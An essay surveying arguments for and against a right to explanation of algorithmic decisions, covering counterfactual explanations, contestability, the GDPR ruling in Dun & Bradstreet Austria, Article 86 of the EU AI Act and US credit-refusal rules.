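In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model to rate its teachers, and the city used the ratings to decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody who would explain them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to introduce a general argument:

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to speak up for themselves in powerful institutions that they cannot avoid. This includes influencing the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected.
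2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations are usually necessary to protect it.
3. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. People have a right to whatever is necessary to protect such an interest at a tolerable cost.
5. So they have a right to explanations.

One objection to the claim that explanations are necessary is that evidence of wrongdoing is enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the worst result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint without ever receiving an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that the father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have known that the score gave them grounds for complaint. They would have needed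 the employer's reasons for thinking the test relevant to the job. This reply is plausible, but it supports a need for legal advice as much as a need for explanations.

An explanation simple enough for most people to understand may be too crude to help them, while one tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh therefore asks only that decision-makers explain the general rules, the reasons for them and what people can usually do to satisfy them, and that people get free expert help. Welfare claimants already get such help from caseworkers. But when Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and had no caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

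Knowing the general rules a system follows can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian system checked for people who had claimed too much in benefits by dividing their yearly income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone might earn $26,000 from six months of seasonal work, then claim benefits for the next six months, when she had no income. The system would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and she might receive a demand to repay the benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see the error without an explanation of their own case.

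In that example, somebody wrote the rule. Vredenburgh suggests explaining a neural network by approximating it with a simpler model whose rules people can read, and describes such explanations as possible and easy to produce. They are, but a simple model can mislead people about the original, as the multiplication example shows, so an explanation that someone could safely rely on may be harder to produce than she allows.

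Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is such a right in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public decisions need reasons all citizens could accept, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A right to an explanation has to secure something valuable, such as the correction of unfair decisions.
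2. In most cases an explanation is superfluous for this purpose, impossible to get, or worse than some other means.
3. Cases in which only an explanation would work do exist, but they are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.
4. So in most cases people have no right to an explanation.

They also see no good reason for defenders of the right to demand more justification for some automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and scientific policy.

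Vredenburgh can answer part of the double-standard objection, because her argument also covers human bureaucracies. In her opening example, from Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Refusing a particular person a loan also differs from setting a policy for everyone, since she may be the only one who knows that her file contains a mistake.

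The objection that such cases are rare is weaker than it looks. Most criminal convictions are presumably sound, yet every defendant may appeal, because nobody can pick out the unsound ones beforehand. If one refusal in 1,000 were wrongful in a way that only an explanation could expose, a lender that refused a million people would wrong 1,000 of them, and without explanations none of them would know. But this reply works only where cheaper measures, such as letting people check their records, would miss the error. Karlan and Kugelberg make a stronger point when they say that other measures are often better.

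Cheon (2025) takes a position between them in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*. On this view, people who build and use algorithms for morally significant decisions have a duty to make them explicable, but stronger considerations, such as accuracy in medical diagnosis or speed in an emergency, can override it. This fits many cases, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy would outweigh Maria's claim to know why she was refused.

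### Reliability, legitimacy and challenge

Much of this dispute comes from expecting one kind of information to serve several purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates the justification for using a model at all from a person's ability to contest one decision. It divides the justification into an epistemic part, which concerns reliability, and a moral part, which concerns fairness and legitimacy.

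Developers and users are responsible for showing that a model is reliable, and Maria can't be expected to do it. The evidence for reliability is the model's record over many cases. Neither a post hoc explanation nor an account of training and scope can replace that record, though each can help reveal its limits.

An explanation of one output usually leaves out the choices that determine whether the model's use is legitimate. In a well-known American case, an algorithm used patients' health costs as a proxy for their health needs, but a patient may cost little because she has trouble getting care. A description of what the developers trained the algorithm to predict would reveal this problem, while a list of the features behind one patient's score would not. For judging whether a model's use is legitimate, an account of the system is generally more useful than a post hoc explanation.

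A person who wants to contest a decision needs information about her own case. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, may not give people all the information they are owed. Lenders and employers usually offer them for recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better result next time. An employer might tell a rejected applicant, Kenji, that he would have been hired with one more year of experience. It may also be true that he would have been hired if he were white. The explanation about experience helps him plan, but only the one about race gives him grounds to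 challenge the decision. If both are correct and the employer can choose which to disclose, it has an obvious reason to choose the one about experience.

Giving people every relevant counterfactual would be laborious. Suppose a woman who isn't white falls two points short of an interview, and the model adds one point for being white and one for being a man. Changing either fact alone would not get her the interview, but changing both would. With $k$ forbidden features of two values each, there are $2^k-1$ combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. These checks would also miss discrimination by proxy. If the model never receives an applicant's race but uses a postcode that closely tracks it, changing the race on the form would not change the result.

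Sometimes a person has grounds to challenge a prediction because a generally sound pattern doesn't apply to him. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much. Learning that his diet made the difference gives him a reason to doubt the prediction. This reason is only an undercutting defeater. It weakens the support for the prediction but doesn't show that the prediction is false, since thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. He could have raised a similar doubt without a counterfactual explanation if he had read in the model's documentation that its developers hadn't tested it on anyone with blood disorders.

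Showing people their records is an easier way to catch plain mistakes than giving them counterfactuals. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts wrongly, it could show her the record and ask her to correct it. A counterfactual might also reveal the mistake, but only if it happened to mention a debt level that she already meets.

A post hoc explanation is most useful for showing that a suspect factor made a difference in a particular case. Behm might learn from an account of the system that employers used a personality test, but not whether a better score would have got him an interview. Counterfactuals suit this purpose because, as Buijsman noted, people can easily check them by running the model again.

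Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Huang and Grote admit that this would be costly and don't say how much cost is acceptable. But they point out that the alternatives critics favour, such as leaving safety to independent institutions, give the affected person no part in the process.

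### What the law requires

The main EU ruling on automated decisions is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed to her indicated that her credit was very good.

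The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gives them a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the person affected in the case, how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

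A company that claims a trade secret must still disclose it to a court or regulator for assessment, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The words "actually applied" also create a difficulty for companies with opaque models, since a simplified model made afterwards may describe a procedure the company never applied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's article on automated decisions, so anyone relying on the ruling should check the current text.

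Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, and applies even when a human makes the final decision.

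It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act's duties on high-risk systems have been postponed, and according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections.

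The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law from the 1970s, entitles a refused credit applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and the regulation under it requires these to be the principal ones. As of 2025, a lender could not simply say that the applicant's score was too low, and the rules made no exception for models that are hard to understand. But the lender did not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" could be a sufficient reason.

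The official commentary on the regulation also left lenders some choice in picking the principal reasons. A lender with a points system could compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Some invented scores show how much this can matter:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 20 |
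| Existing debt | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 21 |

The applicant is furthest behind on credit history, by 15 points, when compared with those who just passed, but on debt, by 17 points, when compared with all applicants. Both answers are true, but they would lead her to do different things before applying again.

These laws differ in whether they ask for reasons for a decision or an account of the system:

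| Law | Reasons for the decision | Account of the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court interprets it | How the company used the person's data to reach this result | The procedure and principles it applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | The system's role in making it |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Not required | Purpose, performance and limits, for the organisation using the system |
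| US credit law | The principal reasons for refusal | Not required |

None of applicants' three rights clearly entitles them to a model's test results. Maria could learn that her debts counted against her without learning how often people with her score repay. The lender will have such figures under the AI Act's requirements on tested accuracy, but Maria will have to depend on the lender or a regulator to look at them.
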